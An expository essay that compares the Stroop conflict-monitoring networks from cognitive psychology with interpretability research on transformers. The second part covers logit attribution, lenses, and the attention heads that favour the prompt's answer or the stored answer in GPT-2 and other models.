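Psychologists described people in terms of one process interfering with another long before language models existed. Their best-known example is the task Stroop published in 1935, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and find the word hard to ignore. Since 1990, psychologists have also built small neural networks that perform the task. Because they chose the wiring themselves, we can check what "conflict" refers to in these networks, which is much harder in a language model.

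### The main results

A typical trial shows a colour word in coloured ink. GREEN in red ink is incongruent, RED in red ink is congruent, and a row of Xs in red ink is neutral. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, summarised the findings that any theory has to explain:

- People read a colour word in about 350 to 450 milliseconds but take 550 to 650 to name the colour of a patch or a row of Xs.
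- An incongruent word slows colour naming by about 100 milliseconds.
- A congruent word speeds it up by only 20 to 50 milliseconds.
- Ink colour has almost no effect on how fast people read the word.

One simple explanation is that reading is faster, so the word reaches the response stage first. If so, showing the colour early enough should make it interfere with reading. Glaser and Glaser tried this in 1982, showing the colour up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and it made no difference to reading times.

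Another explanation is that reading is automatic and colour naming is a voluntary, "controlled" process. MacLeod and Dunbar tested this in 1988 by teaching people to use colour words as names for arbitrary shapes. After one day of practice, ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes had no effect on naming the ink, so colour naming looked like the automatic process. After 20 days and 2,520 trials per shape, the roles had reversed, and the shapes strongly interfered with colour naming. Whether a process looks automatic therefore depends on how much people have practised it relative to the competing process.

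### Two pathways in one network

Cohen and colleagues built a network to explain these results. It has two input units for ink colours (red and green) and two for words (RED and GREEN). Each pair feeds its own pair of intermediate units, and all four intermediate units feed the same two output units, "red" and "green". Signals travel only from input to output.

Each unit has an activation, a number between 0 and 1, and the network updates it over many small cycles. For unit j at cycle t, with a for activation and w for the weight of a connection:

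net_j(t) = Σ a_i(t) w_ij

avg_j(t) = τ net_j(t) + (1 − τ) avg_j(t − 1)

a_j(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−avg_j(t)))

The first line adds up the unit's weighted inputs. The second takes a running average, so activation builds up gradually at a rate set by the constant τ. The third is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is the same as the softmax function for two options when one has a logit of zero.

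The researchers trained the network with backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the correct ones. They showed it every word in every round of training but each colour in only about one round in ten. They never showed it a word and a colour together, so it had no practice with incongruent stimuli. After training, the weight from the word RED to its intermediate unit was 2.63, and the matching weight from red ink was 2.20. The connections from the intermediate units to the outputs were also stronger in the word pathway.

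Two further units represent the current task, colour naming or word reading. Every intermediate unit has a constant input of −4, which leaves it almost unresponsive. Switching on a task unit adds 4 to the intermediate units in its pathway, which cancels the −4. Since every unit in the pathway gets the same 4, the task unit only makes the pathway more sensitive to its input, without favouring "red" or "green".

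Suppose the task is colour naming and the stimulus is GREEN in red ink. We can assume GREEN has the same weight as RED.

- In the colour pathway, the intermediate unit for red receives 2.20 − 4 + 4 = 2.20, which gives an activation of 0.90.
- In the word pathway, the intermediate unit for GREEN receives 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, which gives 0.20.

With no input, the word unit's activation would be about 0.02. The word pathway therefore carries a signal even though the task unit for reading is off, and this signal raises "green" and lowers "red". The model still outputs "red", but it takes longer.

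When the task is reading, the word unit's activation is 0.93 and the unattended colour unit's is 0.14. The colour signal also passes through weaker connections to the outputs, so it hardly affects reading. The asymmetry between the tasks comes entirely from the weights, which differ because of the unequal training.

A separate response mechanism turns activations into reaction times. It keeps a running total for each response. On each cycle, it takes the difference between that response's activation and its strongest rival's, multiplies it by 0.1, and adds the result to the total, along with random noise that averages zero. The first total to reach 1 determines the response. If "red" has an activation of 0.9 and "green" has 0.1, the total for "red" grows by about 0.08 per cycle and reaches 1 after about 12 cycles. If the activations are 0.7 and 0.3, it takes about 25 cycles.

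The logistic function also explains why incongruent words slow people down more than congruent words speed them up. If the "red" output unit receives an input of 1 when there is no word, and a word adds or subtracts 1, then a congruent word raises the unit's activation from 0.73 to 0.88, but an incongruent one lowers it to 0.50. Several earlier researchers had proposed separate mechanisms for the two effects.

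To simulate the shape experiment, Cohen and colleagues added a third pathway and trained it for as many trials as MacLeod and Dunbar's participants had completed. The roles of shapes and colours reversed as they had in people, but the fit wasn't perfect. In people, a word shown more than 200 milliseconds before the colour causes very little interference, but in the network it still causes a lot. After five days of practice, shape naming and colour naming interfered with each other substantially in people but only slightly in the network.

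The network computes a single function from inputs to outputs, but it contains competing processes. It could still read words without its colour pathway and name colours without its word pathway. The task units are a controller, but they don't monitor conflict, because the experimenter switches them on and off.

### Measuring conflict and adjusting control

Botvinick and colleagues wanted to explain how control could adjust itself. They started from Cohen and Huston's 1994 version of the Stroop network, in which signals travel in both directions between layers and units in the same layer inhibit each other. When "red" becomes more active, it reduces the activity of "green" on the next cycle, and vice versa.

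They defined conflict as "the simultaneous activation of mutually inhibiting units". To measure it, they borrowed a quantity called energy from John Hopfield's 1982 work on networks with feedback. Counting each pair of units once, it is:

E = −Σ a_i a_j w_ij

Inhibitory weights are negative, so the energy is positive when two competing units are both active. If the weight between "red" and "green" is −1, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give an energy of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Activations of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, nearly three times as much. If "green" is inactive, the energy is zero no matter how active "red" is.

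Unlike the entropy of a split output, energy depends on how strong the competing activations are. Activations of 0.5 and 0.5 are as evenly balanced as activations of 0.9 and 0.9, but the first pair has an energy of 0.25 and the second 0.81. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in 1960 that a measure of conflict should grow with the strength of the competing responses, as well as with their number and how evenly matched they are. A measure based on next-token probabilities can't capture that strength, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

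A monitoring unit reads the energy of the output units, and its value sets the strength of control, C, for the next trial:

C(t + 1) = λ C(t) + (1 − λ)(α E(t) + β)

Here t is the trial number, λ sets how much of the previous level of control carries over, and α and β convert energy into control. The researchers applied this rule to several tasks, including the flanker task, in which people identify the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH. For that task they set λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08, and summed energy over all the cycles in a trial.

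Suppose control, C, is 1.8. If the trial's energy is 0.09, control on the next trial is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.09 + 1.08) = 1.64. If the energy is 0.25, control on the next trial is 1.99. In this network, C is the input to the attention unit for the middle letter, and the unit on each side gets (3 − C)/2. The middle unit therefore gets about 2.4 times as much input as each side unit after the low-conflict trial and about four times as much after the high-conflict trial, so the outer letters have less influence after high conflict.

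Gratton, Coles and Donchin had found this pattern in people in 1992. After a trial with incompatible letters, participants were faster if the next trial was also incompatible and slower if it was compatible. In the Stroop network, C instead sets the input to the colour-naming unit, and λ is 0.95, so control changes over many trials. This network reproduced the finding that incongruent words interfere less when they are common. In a third network, the same rule made responses slower and more accurate after an error, as happens in people.

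Conflict in this sense can occur without an override or a mistake. The researchers also tested a network that completes words from their first two letters. The letters FI activated FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE, and energy was higher and lasted longer than when the network read a whole word. All four completions are acceptable, but their units inhibit each other.

Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, responds to conflict. Their networks predicted that conflict on an incongruent trial would be greater when control was weak. In 2000, a scanning study by Carter and colleagues found that the region was more active on incongruent Stroop trials when these were rare, which is when people should be focusing least on the ink colour.

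The theory also explains a brain signal that follows mistakes in fast tasks, peaking 100 to 150 milliseconds after muscle activity begins. In the flanker network, the stimulus keeps activating the correct response while the wrong one is still active, so energy peaks just after an error. When Dehaene and colleagues made people wait two seconds before responding, their errors did not produce the signal. The conflict would have had time to resolve during the wait.

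### Criticisms and replies

Critics have questioned whether the brain region really responds to conflict, and whether people's adjustments from trial to trial depend on conflict at all.

The first criticism is that incongruent trials take longer, so a region that is active for as long as someone is working on a trial will show more activity on them even if it doesn't measure conflict. Grinband, Savitsky and colleagues (2010) argued in *The Dorsal Medial Frontal Cortex is Sensitive to Time on Task* that this explains activity in the area where the theory locates the monitor. The reply, *Errors of interpretation and modeling*, objected that they wrongly assumed conflict must be greater on all incongruent trials. In the 2001 networks, random noise also makes conflict vary between trials of the same type, and trials with more conflict tend to take longer. Activity that increases with reaction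 time is therefore compatible with both theories.

Grinband, Savitskaya and colleagues (2011) replied in *Conflict, error likelihood, and RT*, so the exchange did not settle the matter. A more useful test is to look for conflict-related activity that time on task can't explain. *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict are not Sensitive to Time on Task* reports such activity for eye movements, which supports the conflict theory at least for that kind of response.

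The second criticism is that people may be learning which responses to expect. Suppose an experimenter makes most trials incongruent by usually printing BLUE in green ink. People who read BLUE can then prepare to say "green", which speeds up the incongruent trials. Schmidt (2014), in *Contingencies and attentional capture*, argued that this kind of learning reduces interference without any adjustment to conflict. Other researchers had replied that interference sometimes also shrinks when the mostly incongruent words don't strongly predict a response. Schmidt answered that predictive words may attract more attention because they are informative, which would confound comparisons with unpredictive words.

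This problem is hard to avoid. *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects* explains that researchers often use more colours to avoid repeating the same stimulus on successive trials, but keep half the trials congruent. With four colours, pairing words and inks at random would make only a quarter of trials congruent. When half are congruent, RED appears in red ink on half its trials and in each other colour on only about a sixth, so the word predicts the answer. Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche (2015), in *Is conflict adaptation an illusion?*, raised the same concern more generally about the frequencies, sequences and timing in these experiments. The problem would also affect a language model given a prompt full of incongruent examples, because it could use the words to predict the answers.

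People may also learn the timing of a task. Schmidt, Lemercier and De Houwer (2014), in *Context-specific temporal learning with non-conflict stimuli*, replaced incongruent stimuli with letters that were merely hard to see. Most letters at one location on the screen were easy to identify, and most at the other were hard. The researchers proposed that people get used to the pace of each location, which can produce a pattern resembling conflict adaptation without any conflict.

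Kerns, Cohen and colleagues, in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, controlled for repeated stimuli in the Stroop task and found that conflict-related activity in the anterior cingulate on one trial predicted adjustments in behaviour afterwards. This supports the theory more directly than a change in reaction times alone. But it is a correlation, and controlling for repetition does not by itself rule out learned expectations.

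A third criticism concerns the 2001 Stroop network. Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels reported in 2003 that interference was smaller for words that usually appeared in a mismatched colour, even when other words in the same list usually appeared in a matching one. People can't know which kind of word is coming, so a level of control set before each trial can't explain the difference. *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* (Blais, Robidoux and colleagues, 2007) showed that the network failed to reproduce the effect and presented a version that adjusts control separately for each word.

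That change creates a new difficulty, according to *Conflict components of the Stroop effect and their "control"*. People have to read a word to know that it usually causes conflict, but control in these networks is supposed to stop them from reading it. Some researchers have proposed that control can also act after reading has begun. The result is a problem for the 2001 version of the theory, but not for the general idea that conflict can regulate control.

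### How a transformer differs

The 2001 Stroop network contains literal conflict, whatever happens in the human brain. It has separate pathways, response units that inhibit each other, and a monitor that measures those units' joint activity.

The 1990 network had two separate pathways by design. Training set the strength of each but could not merge them. In a transformer, all the components share one residual stream, so later layers can read whatever earlier ones have written. Training might still produce separate routes for recall and copying, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

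Mutual inhibition needs repeated cycles, but a transformer runs each layer only once to compute the next token. The softmax function doesn't produce mutual inhibition either, because raising the logit for "Google" lowers the probability of "Apple" without changing the logit for "Apple". Inhibition could still occur in one direction if a later layer reads what an earlier layer has added and cancels it. A stack of layers could also imitate a fixed number of cycles, but researchers would need to find evidence of this in a trained model.

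A Stroop-like effect is not evidence of mutual inhibition. The output units of the 1990 network have no connections to each other, so its energy, the 2001 measure of conflict, is always zero, even for GREEN in red ink. Yet the network reproduces the main Stroop results. A transformer could also show interference without mutual inhibition, because a familiar association adds to the wrong answer's score. The interference would not slow its answer, since it runs the same number of layers for every token. It could only change the probabilities, which may be why the Stroop result from *CogBattery* appeared as wrong answers.

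The monitor is also a designed part of the 2001 network. Cutting its connection to the control units would remove the adjustments between trials but leave the interference. Ordinary transformers have no such built-in monitor, but their architecture could support one. Attention heads at later positions can read vectors from earlier positions, so a trace of opposing contributions at one token could affect how the model computes the next.

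## Whether opposed contributions to a logit amount to competition

The pathways in a trained transformer aren't labelled "recall" or "copying", so researchers looking for competition often start with what each part of the network adds to the logits. When Ortu and colleagues did this for prompts like the iPhone one, several attention heads in GPT-2 small strongly favoured the copied answer ("Google") over the true one ("Apple"), and two heads strongly favoured the true one. Whether these opposed contributions are evidence of rival processes depends on how the researchers obtained the numbers.

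### Splitting a logit into contributions

The method is direct logit attribution, which works out how much each part of the network adds to a logit. Let r be the residual stream at the final position after the last layer, which is the sum of the starting vector and every part's output there:

r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Before computing the logits, the model normalises r. It subtracts the average of r's entries, divides by a number s that measures how large they are, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Only the division is a problem, because s depends on all the outputs together. If researchers take s from the actual run and treat it as a constant, the calculation becomes linear, and they can apply it to each output separately:

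logit(Google) = (u·c₁)/s + (u·c₂)/s + … + (u·cₙ)/s

Here u is Google's row of the final matrix, adjusted for the other two steps, and u·c is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each term is the direct contribution of one part. Some models also add a constant that is the same for every prompt.

Freezing s gives the right total but can misstate a part's effect. Suppose the stream has two entries, normalising only divides it by its length, and parts A and B each output (3, 4). The sum is (6, 8), which has length 10 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Without B, the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5 and also normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Removing B therefore changes no logit, but direct logit attribution assigns half of every logit to B. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining the outputs of a video model, corrects for this. In that model, 32 to 44% of the direction that plain attribution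 uses lay along the stream itself, and adding to the stream along its own direction changes only its length.

A contribution to a single logit also means little on its own, because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. A head that adds 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose what to compare a contribution with. If a head adds 2 to the logit for "Google", 3 to the logit for "Apple" and 0 on average across the vocabulary, it supports "Google" relative to the average word but opposes it relative to "Apple".

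When researchers remove parts of a network, the residual stream usually shrinks and so does its normalization scale s, which can raise logits for reasons unrelated to the word being studied. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) therefore measures damage by the margin, which is the predicted token's logit minus its strongest competitor's. In some models, the raw logit and the margin gave different directions for an effect up to 45% of the time.

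### Reading the stream before the last layer

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In the largest GPT-2, early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right kind, and the final prediction usually appeared well before the last layer. But when a sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the prediction of the second "plasma" appeared only in the very last layers.

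Ortu and colleagues used the lens to follow both answers through GPT-2 small. Both logits rose from below 1 to around 15, and the copied answer started to pull ahead after the fifth layer. Both logits are read from the same vector at each layer, so a graph of them does not show that two processes are racing.

The readings may also be wrong, because the lens assumes that middle layers represent a word in the same way as the last layer. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same thing, and the lens would then produce nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported similar problems in real models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often just the input word in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some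 words too much probability, with a bias of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. An early lead for "Google" could therefore come partly from the lens, and subtracting the reading for "Apple" would not remove a bias that differs between the two words.

The tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues' alternative, uses a separate translation for each layer, trained so that its reading matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. This training greatly reduces the bias but creates a different problem. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), critics found that on prompts with unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip those steps and show the final answer. It could therefore make a conflict look settled at layers where it is still unresolved.

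Those critics, Gurnee and colleagues, proposed the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer would change the output, averaged over many prompts and positions. This is closer to the evidence needed for a causal claim. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens works best in the middle layers, roughly 38 to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it mostly reads single tokens.

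### How the division determines the signs

Direct logit attribution at the last layer avoids most of these problems, because it uses the final matrix where the model does. The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as a part. As an invented example, suppose three parts contribute +3, −1 and +0.5 to Google's lead over Apple. The lead is 2.5, so "Google" is e^2.5, or about 12.2, times as probable as "Apple". A researcher could divide the same network differently:

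| Division | Contributions to Google's lead | Total against Google | Lead | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts | +3, −1, +0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 12.2 to 1 |
| First two merged | +2, +0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 12.2 to 1 |
| Third split in two | +3, −1, +2.5, −2 | 3 | 2.5 | 12.2 to 1 |

The network and its output are the same in all three rows, but the opposition disappears in the second and triples in the third. Merging parts can never increase the total opposition, because |a + b| is at most |a| + |b|, so splitting them can never reduce it. If the whole network counts as one part, there is no opposition.

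Layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0) contains two heads that strongly favour the copied answer and one that strongly favours the true one, so the total for the layer's whole attention block shows only the net effect of its heads.

Oskin divided a network with GPT-2 small's architecture into 46,080 components, each either a single unit of a feed-forward block or one of the 64 channels that make up a head's output. The contributions against the predicted word typically added up to 20 times the net contribution in its favour, and across 18 models the median was seven times. The 53 largest contributions were enough to reach 90% of the net, but it took 23,971 components to reach 90% of the total when signs were ignored. If every opposed contribution counted as competition, there would be heavy competition over almost every word, including words the model predicts with confidence.

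### Whether heads are the right parts

A good reason to prefer heads to channels is that each head computes its own attention weights, so where it reads from does not depend on the other heads in its layer. The channels inside a head lack this independence. If we rotated the 64 numbers that a head carries and built the opposite rotation into its output matrix, the head would produce exactly the same output, but each channel's contribution could change. The contributions of individual channels are therefore partly arbitrary. Feed-forward units are less arbitrary than channels because each applies a non-linear function to its own input.

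The case for heads over whole layers is weaker, because researchers can switch off a layer as easily as a head. Heads are more useful only if they do different things from one another and each does the same thing across many prompts.

Even a single head can combine two contributions. A head's output is a weighted sum over the earlier positions it reads, so researchers can divide it by source word. A head that adds 2 to Google's lead might be adding 3 because of one word in the prompt and subtracting 1 because of another. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses such a split to measure how much of the next token's logit comes from each of two groups of input tokens. For an instruction override, this split may be more informative than a list of heads, since the question is often whether the instruction had any effect.

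### Additive recall of facts

Splitting heads by source word was one contribution of an influential early study of how models recall facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, mostly studied Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads read "The Colosseum" and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
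- Relation heads read "is in the country of" and raise the names of many countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads do both, with separate contributions from the two parts of the prompt.
- Feed-forward blocks also raise many countries.

Subject heads do this even when their information is irrelevant. Given a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one still raised "basketball".

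With invented numbers, the two simplest kinds of head could combine like this:

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Each kind of head alone leaves a tie, but together they make "Italy" about 7.4 times as probable as either alternative. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif, in which several qualitatively different parts each raise the right answer and are more reliable summed than alone.

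The subject heads contribute +2 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Spain", and the relation heads contribute −2, although both behave as before. This can look like a conflict, but the same parts of a model can cooperate on one pair of words and oppose each other on another. An experimenter who puts a false answer in a prompt and measures it against the true one is choosing a pair on which opposition is likely.

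The evidence for additive recall was limited. The researchers wrote their small dataset by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions. They also found preliminary evidence that relation heads depended more on the subject in larger models, which would blur the distinction between the two kinds of head.

Oskin's later results partly support the idea that a prediction can rest on several groups of components, though they come from ordinary text. When the search found a small set of components that could produce the predicted word alone, it found more than one such set about half the time. In Chughtai and colleagues' account, by contrast, most individual mechanisms could not do the task alone. The two studies divided their networks differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

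### Opposition without rivals

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate additivity with a made-up network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false". For 12, "true" leads by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. For 4, it trails by 0.5. The constant opposes "true" on every input, but it isn't a rival process, because it doesn't respond to the input and only sets how much evidence the network needs to answer "true".

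Contributions can also oppose each other because one part of the model removes what another wrote. The stream has limited room, and later heads may clear out information that the model no longer needs. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in a four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote roughly the negative of what one head in the first layer had written, and together they typically removed about 91% of its output. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from these six heads, most of the removal stopped.

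Neither the first head nor the later heads are necessarily responding to which word should come next, although direct logit attribution makes them appear to disagree about it. The first head seems to support one answer, and the later heads seem to cancel about 61% of that support on average. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicted "bottom", and the first head appeared to contribute to its lead over "top". When the researchers replaced that head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution hardly changed, so it couldn't have come from anything in the prompt about cupboards.

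The erasing heads also fail the test for rival processes, because most of their output disappears when the first head's output does. It makes more sense to treat the first head and its erasers as one part, which removes most of the opposition. Janiak and colleagues studied a single head in a very small model, so they don't show how common erasure is elsewhere, but they do show that opposite signs are not enough to identify a conflict.

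Oskin looked directly for components that suppress a particular word. The test used 100 pairs of positions per model. In each pair, the last four tokens were the same, but earlier text led to different confident predictions, and each context's predicted word was treated as the loser in the other context. In at least 95% of the pairs, the net contribution to the loser's logit was still positive, and the loser lost because the winner's was larger, typically by three to five logits. Removing eight of the components that most lowered the loser made it win in only 8 to 26% of pairs, and the effect was about the same for any other word. Removing eight of the components that supported the winner changed the prediction in 30 to 72% of pairs.

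This is evidence against the idea that models usually suppress a losing answer, at least in ordinary text. Prompts that repeat a false sentence might be different. The two GPT-2 small heads that favour the true answer mostly lower the copied word's logit, which is called copy suppression. But these heads may not be responding to whether the word is false, since Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* that such heads also lower a true answer when the prompt states it.

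### Whether only the total is real

Cartwright's doubts about component forces raise the more basic question of whether the contributions exist at all, or only their sum. Lewis Creary defended component forces, but Jessica Wilson later argued that they would be superfluous causes, since the resultant already causes the motion.

Wilson's argument has a strong counterpart for logits. The softmax function uses only the totals. The network adds up all the vectors and multiplies the sum by the final matrix once, so it never calculates the +3 or the −1. A researcher calculates those separately. If a lead of 2.5 is enough to cause the probabilities, then naming +3 and −1 as further causes counts the same causes twice.

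Creary's defence relied on distinguishing laws about individual influences from laws about how influences combine. In the same way, a copying head can raise the logit of "Google" whenever it attends to that word, whether or not another head lowers it. The total logit has no comparable rule, so to predict it for a new prompt we have to work out what each part will contribute and add the results.

The case for treating components as real is in one way stronger here than in physics. A head's output is a separate vector in the computer's memory before the network adds it to the stream, and heads in later layers can respond to it. The output therefore has effects besides its direct contribution to the final sum, which partly answers the objection that counting both the components and their sum is double counting. But these effects also mean that the direct contribution is only part of the head's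 influence.

Two networks can also have the same total but respond differently when the prompt changes. Suppose one network has a single head that adds 2 to Google's lead, and another has one head that adds 3 and a second that subtracts 1. Both make "Google" about 7.4 times as probable as "Apple". If a change to the prompt removes the contribution of the head that subtracts 1 and affects nothing else, the odds stay at 7.4 in the first network and rise to about 20 in the other. This difference could not have been predicted from the totals for the original prompt alone.

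## Attention heads that favour the context and heads that favour memory

Researchers who study context-memory conflict have named attention heads after the answer they support. A context head supports the answer in the prompt, and a memory head supports the answer that the model stored during training. These names are useful only if a head keeps supporting the same kind of answer when the prompt changes, which its contribution on one prompt cannot show. In 2023 and 2024, three groups reported heads that seemed consistent in this way, and other researchers have since tested the idea on new wordings, subjects and models.

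### The first reports

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick began this work in 2023 with *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. Their prompts stated a false capital for a country and then asked what its capital was. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary, models gave the stored capital more often when the country was more common in the training text. Campregher and colleagues report that Yu's group then used direct logit attribution to find the heads that supported each answer in Pythia-1.4B, and multiplied the strength of those heads by a constant. Weakening a head that supported the true capital made that answer much less frequent. Strengthening such heads had a limited effect, and the share of true answers never exceeded 20%.

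Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, introduced the terms "memory head" and "context head". They used similar prompts about capitals and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without the false statement. To trace how information reached the last position of the prompt in GPT-2 XL, they set attention weights to zero across several neighbouring layers at a time. The last position depended on attention to the question in the early and middle layers, and on attention to the statement about the capital in later layers. When the model was going to give the stored answer, blocking the last position's attention to the false capital made the stored answer more probable, but blocking its attention to the country's name in the same statement made the stored answer less probable. Jin and colleagues concluded that some late heads recall the stored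 capital and others copy the stated one.

Their strongest evidence came from removing the heads that worked against the answer they wanted. They ranked the heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows a head's effect only along chosen connections. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

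Another of their experiments is harder to describe in terms of "context heads" and "memory heads". When the prompt contained both the true statement and the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. But the model was copying that capital from the prompt, and the last position no longer depended on the country's name. Sorting heads only by the answer they raised would class the heads that did this copying as memory heads.

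Ortu and colleagues covered a wider range of facts. They built 10,000 "Redefine" prompts from CounterFact, a collection of facts that each come with a false ending, and kept only single-token answers. GPT-2 small favoured the answer given in the prompt 96% of the time.

The two heads that strongly favoured the true answer were L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero) and L11H10. L10H7 accounted for 33% of the total negative contribution to the false answer's lead, and L11H10 for 37%.

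In each of these two heads, Ortu and colleagues next multiplied by 5 the attention weight that determines how much the last position reads from the false answer. They left the other weights unchanged, so each head wrote five times as much of whatever it took from that word. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change in three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Removing the two GPT-2 heads reduced true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

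Campregher and colleagues reproduced these results and added a control. When they boosted randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to 10 times, GPT-2 small still mostly gave the false answer, so the effect depends on which heads are boosted. Boosting the original heads also worked when the two sentences had different forms. For prompts like "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", it raised the share of true answers from 22% to 77%.

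### Heads that suppress copying

L10H7 and L11H10 mainly attended to "Google", as the copying heads did. This surprised Ortu and colleagues, since a head that recalls who made the iPhone would be expected to attend to "iPhone". The two heads raised the logit of "Apple" by less than the average for their layers, but they lowered the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the network. If that reduction comes entirely from attending to "Google", multiplying the attention weight by 5 would increase their combined reduction from about 2.2 to about 10.9. "Apple" then becomes the top prediction because the logit of "Google", its main competitor, has fallen.

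McDougall and colleagues had already studied L10H7 in 2023 and called its behaviour copy suppression. If a text contains "developed by Google" and "developed by" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Google", while a copy-suppressing head lowers it.

The heads might lower words that the model has stored as false, in which case "factual head" would still be a reasonable name, or they might lower any word that the model is about to repeat. Campregher and colleagues tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads lowered only false words, boosting them should have made little difference. But GPT-2 small's share of true answers fell below 90% when the multiplier was 5 and below 70% when it was 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at 10, and when it missed the answer it mostly continued with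 "the" or "also".

This is good evidence for the second reading. An editor who deletes every repeated name will remove a false name from one article and a true one from another, and comparing the two articles would show that she isn't checking facts.

If L10H7 and L11H10 belong to a rival process, that process has to produce its own response without help from copying. These two heads have little effect unless the prompt contains a word for the model to repeat, and even then they only lower that word's score, so "Apple" has to come from elsewhere in the model.

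### Where the true answer comes from

In most of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was already in the sentence. Dotsinski and colleagues noticed that many prompts asked which company made a product whose name begins with the company's name, such as "Nintendo DS Lite" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Campregher and colleagues counted 6,229 such prompts among the 10,000 and tested them separately. They used a multiplier of 10, which worked slightly better than 5 in their tests. The boosted model gave the true answer in 71% of the prompts that contained it and in 23% of the rest. In 45% of the rest, it gave neither answer.

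The overall success rate of about 50% therefore averages two very different groups (0.62 × 71 + 0.38 × 23 ≈ 53). The boost strengthens suppression only at the position of the false answer, so the model can still copy "Nintendo" from the product's name. In many of the cases where memory seemed to override copying, the model may have copied the correct answer from the prompt instead of recalling it.

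Part of the gap could arise because GPT-2 small did not know the true answer to almost half of the 10,000 prompts. If most of those prompts had no hint in the product's name, the model would have had no stored answer to give when the false one was suppressed. Pythia-6.9B knew far more of its answers, and only 2,855 of its 10,000 prompts contained the true answer. Boosting the heads raised true answers in the remaining prompts from about 30% to about 40%. This modest gain suggests that the larger model recalls some facts once copying is weaker.

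The question-style prompts of Dotsinski and colleagues show the effect of suppression most clearly. Before they boosted the two heads, GPT-2 small split its 4,329 answers almost evenly:

| Answers to question prompts | Before the boost | After the boost |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False answer from the prompt | 2,171 | 175 |
| Some other word | 0 | 1,403 |

The boost eliminated 1,996 false answers, but the number of true ones grew by only 593. The model completed the other 1,403 prompts with some other word. After the boost, true answers made up 94% of the true and false answers combined, but only 64% of all answers. If the head supplied stored facts, the boost should have turned more of the false answers into true ones.

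### Other models and other subjects

Dotsinski and colleagues also looked for specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model about the size of Pythia-6.9B. Only one head, L27H20, stood out for supporting the copied answer, and support for the true answer was spread thinly over many heads. Either switching off L27H20 or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer produced the small gain in true answers mentioned earlier, from 15% to 22%.

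There are two plausible explanations. Llama may distribute the work over more heads, so that no small group determines the answer. Or the method may miss the important heads because it reads each head's output directly as logits. About half of the final logit of both answers appeared only in Llama's last layer, a jump the researchers could not explain. We can't tell from their results which explanation is right, but under either one, the small groups of heads in GPT-2 are a poor guide to larger models.

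The subject of the prompt matters as well. More than half of the prompts for GPT-2 small were about vehicles or computers, where product names often contain the answer. After the boost, the true answer predominated over the copied one in only three subject categories, including these two. Dotsinski and colleagues tested the same heads on a second dataset, but only 228 prompts passed their filters, too few for a firm conclusion.

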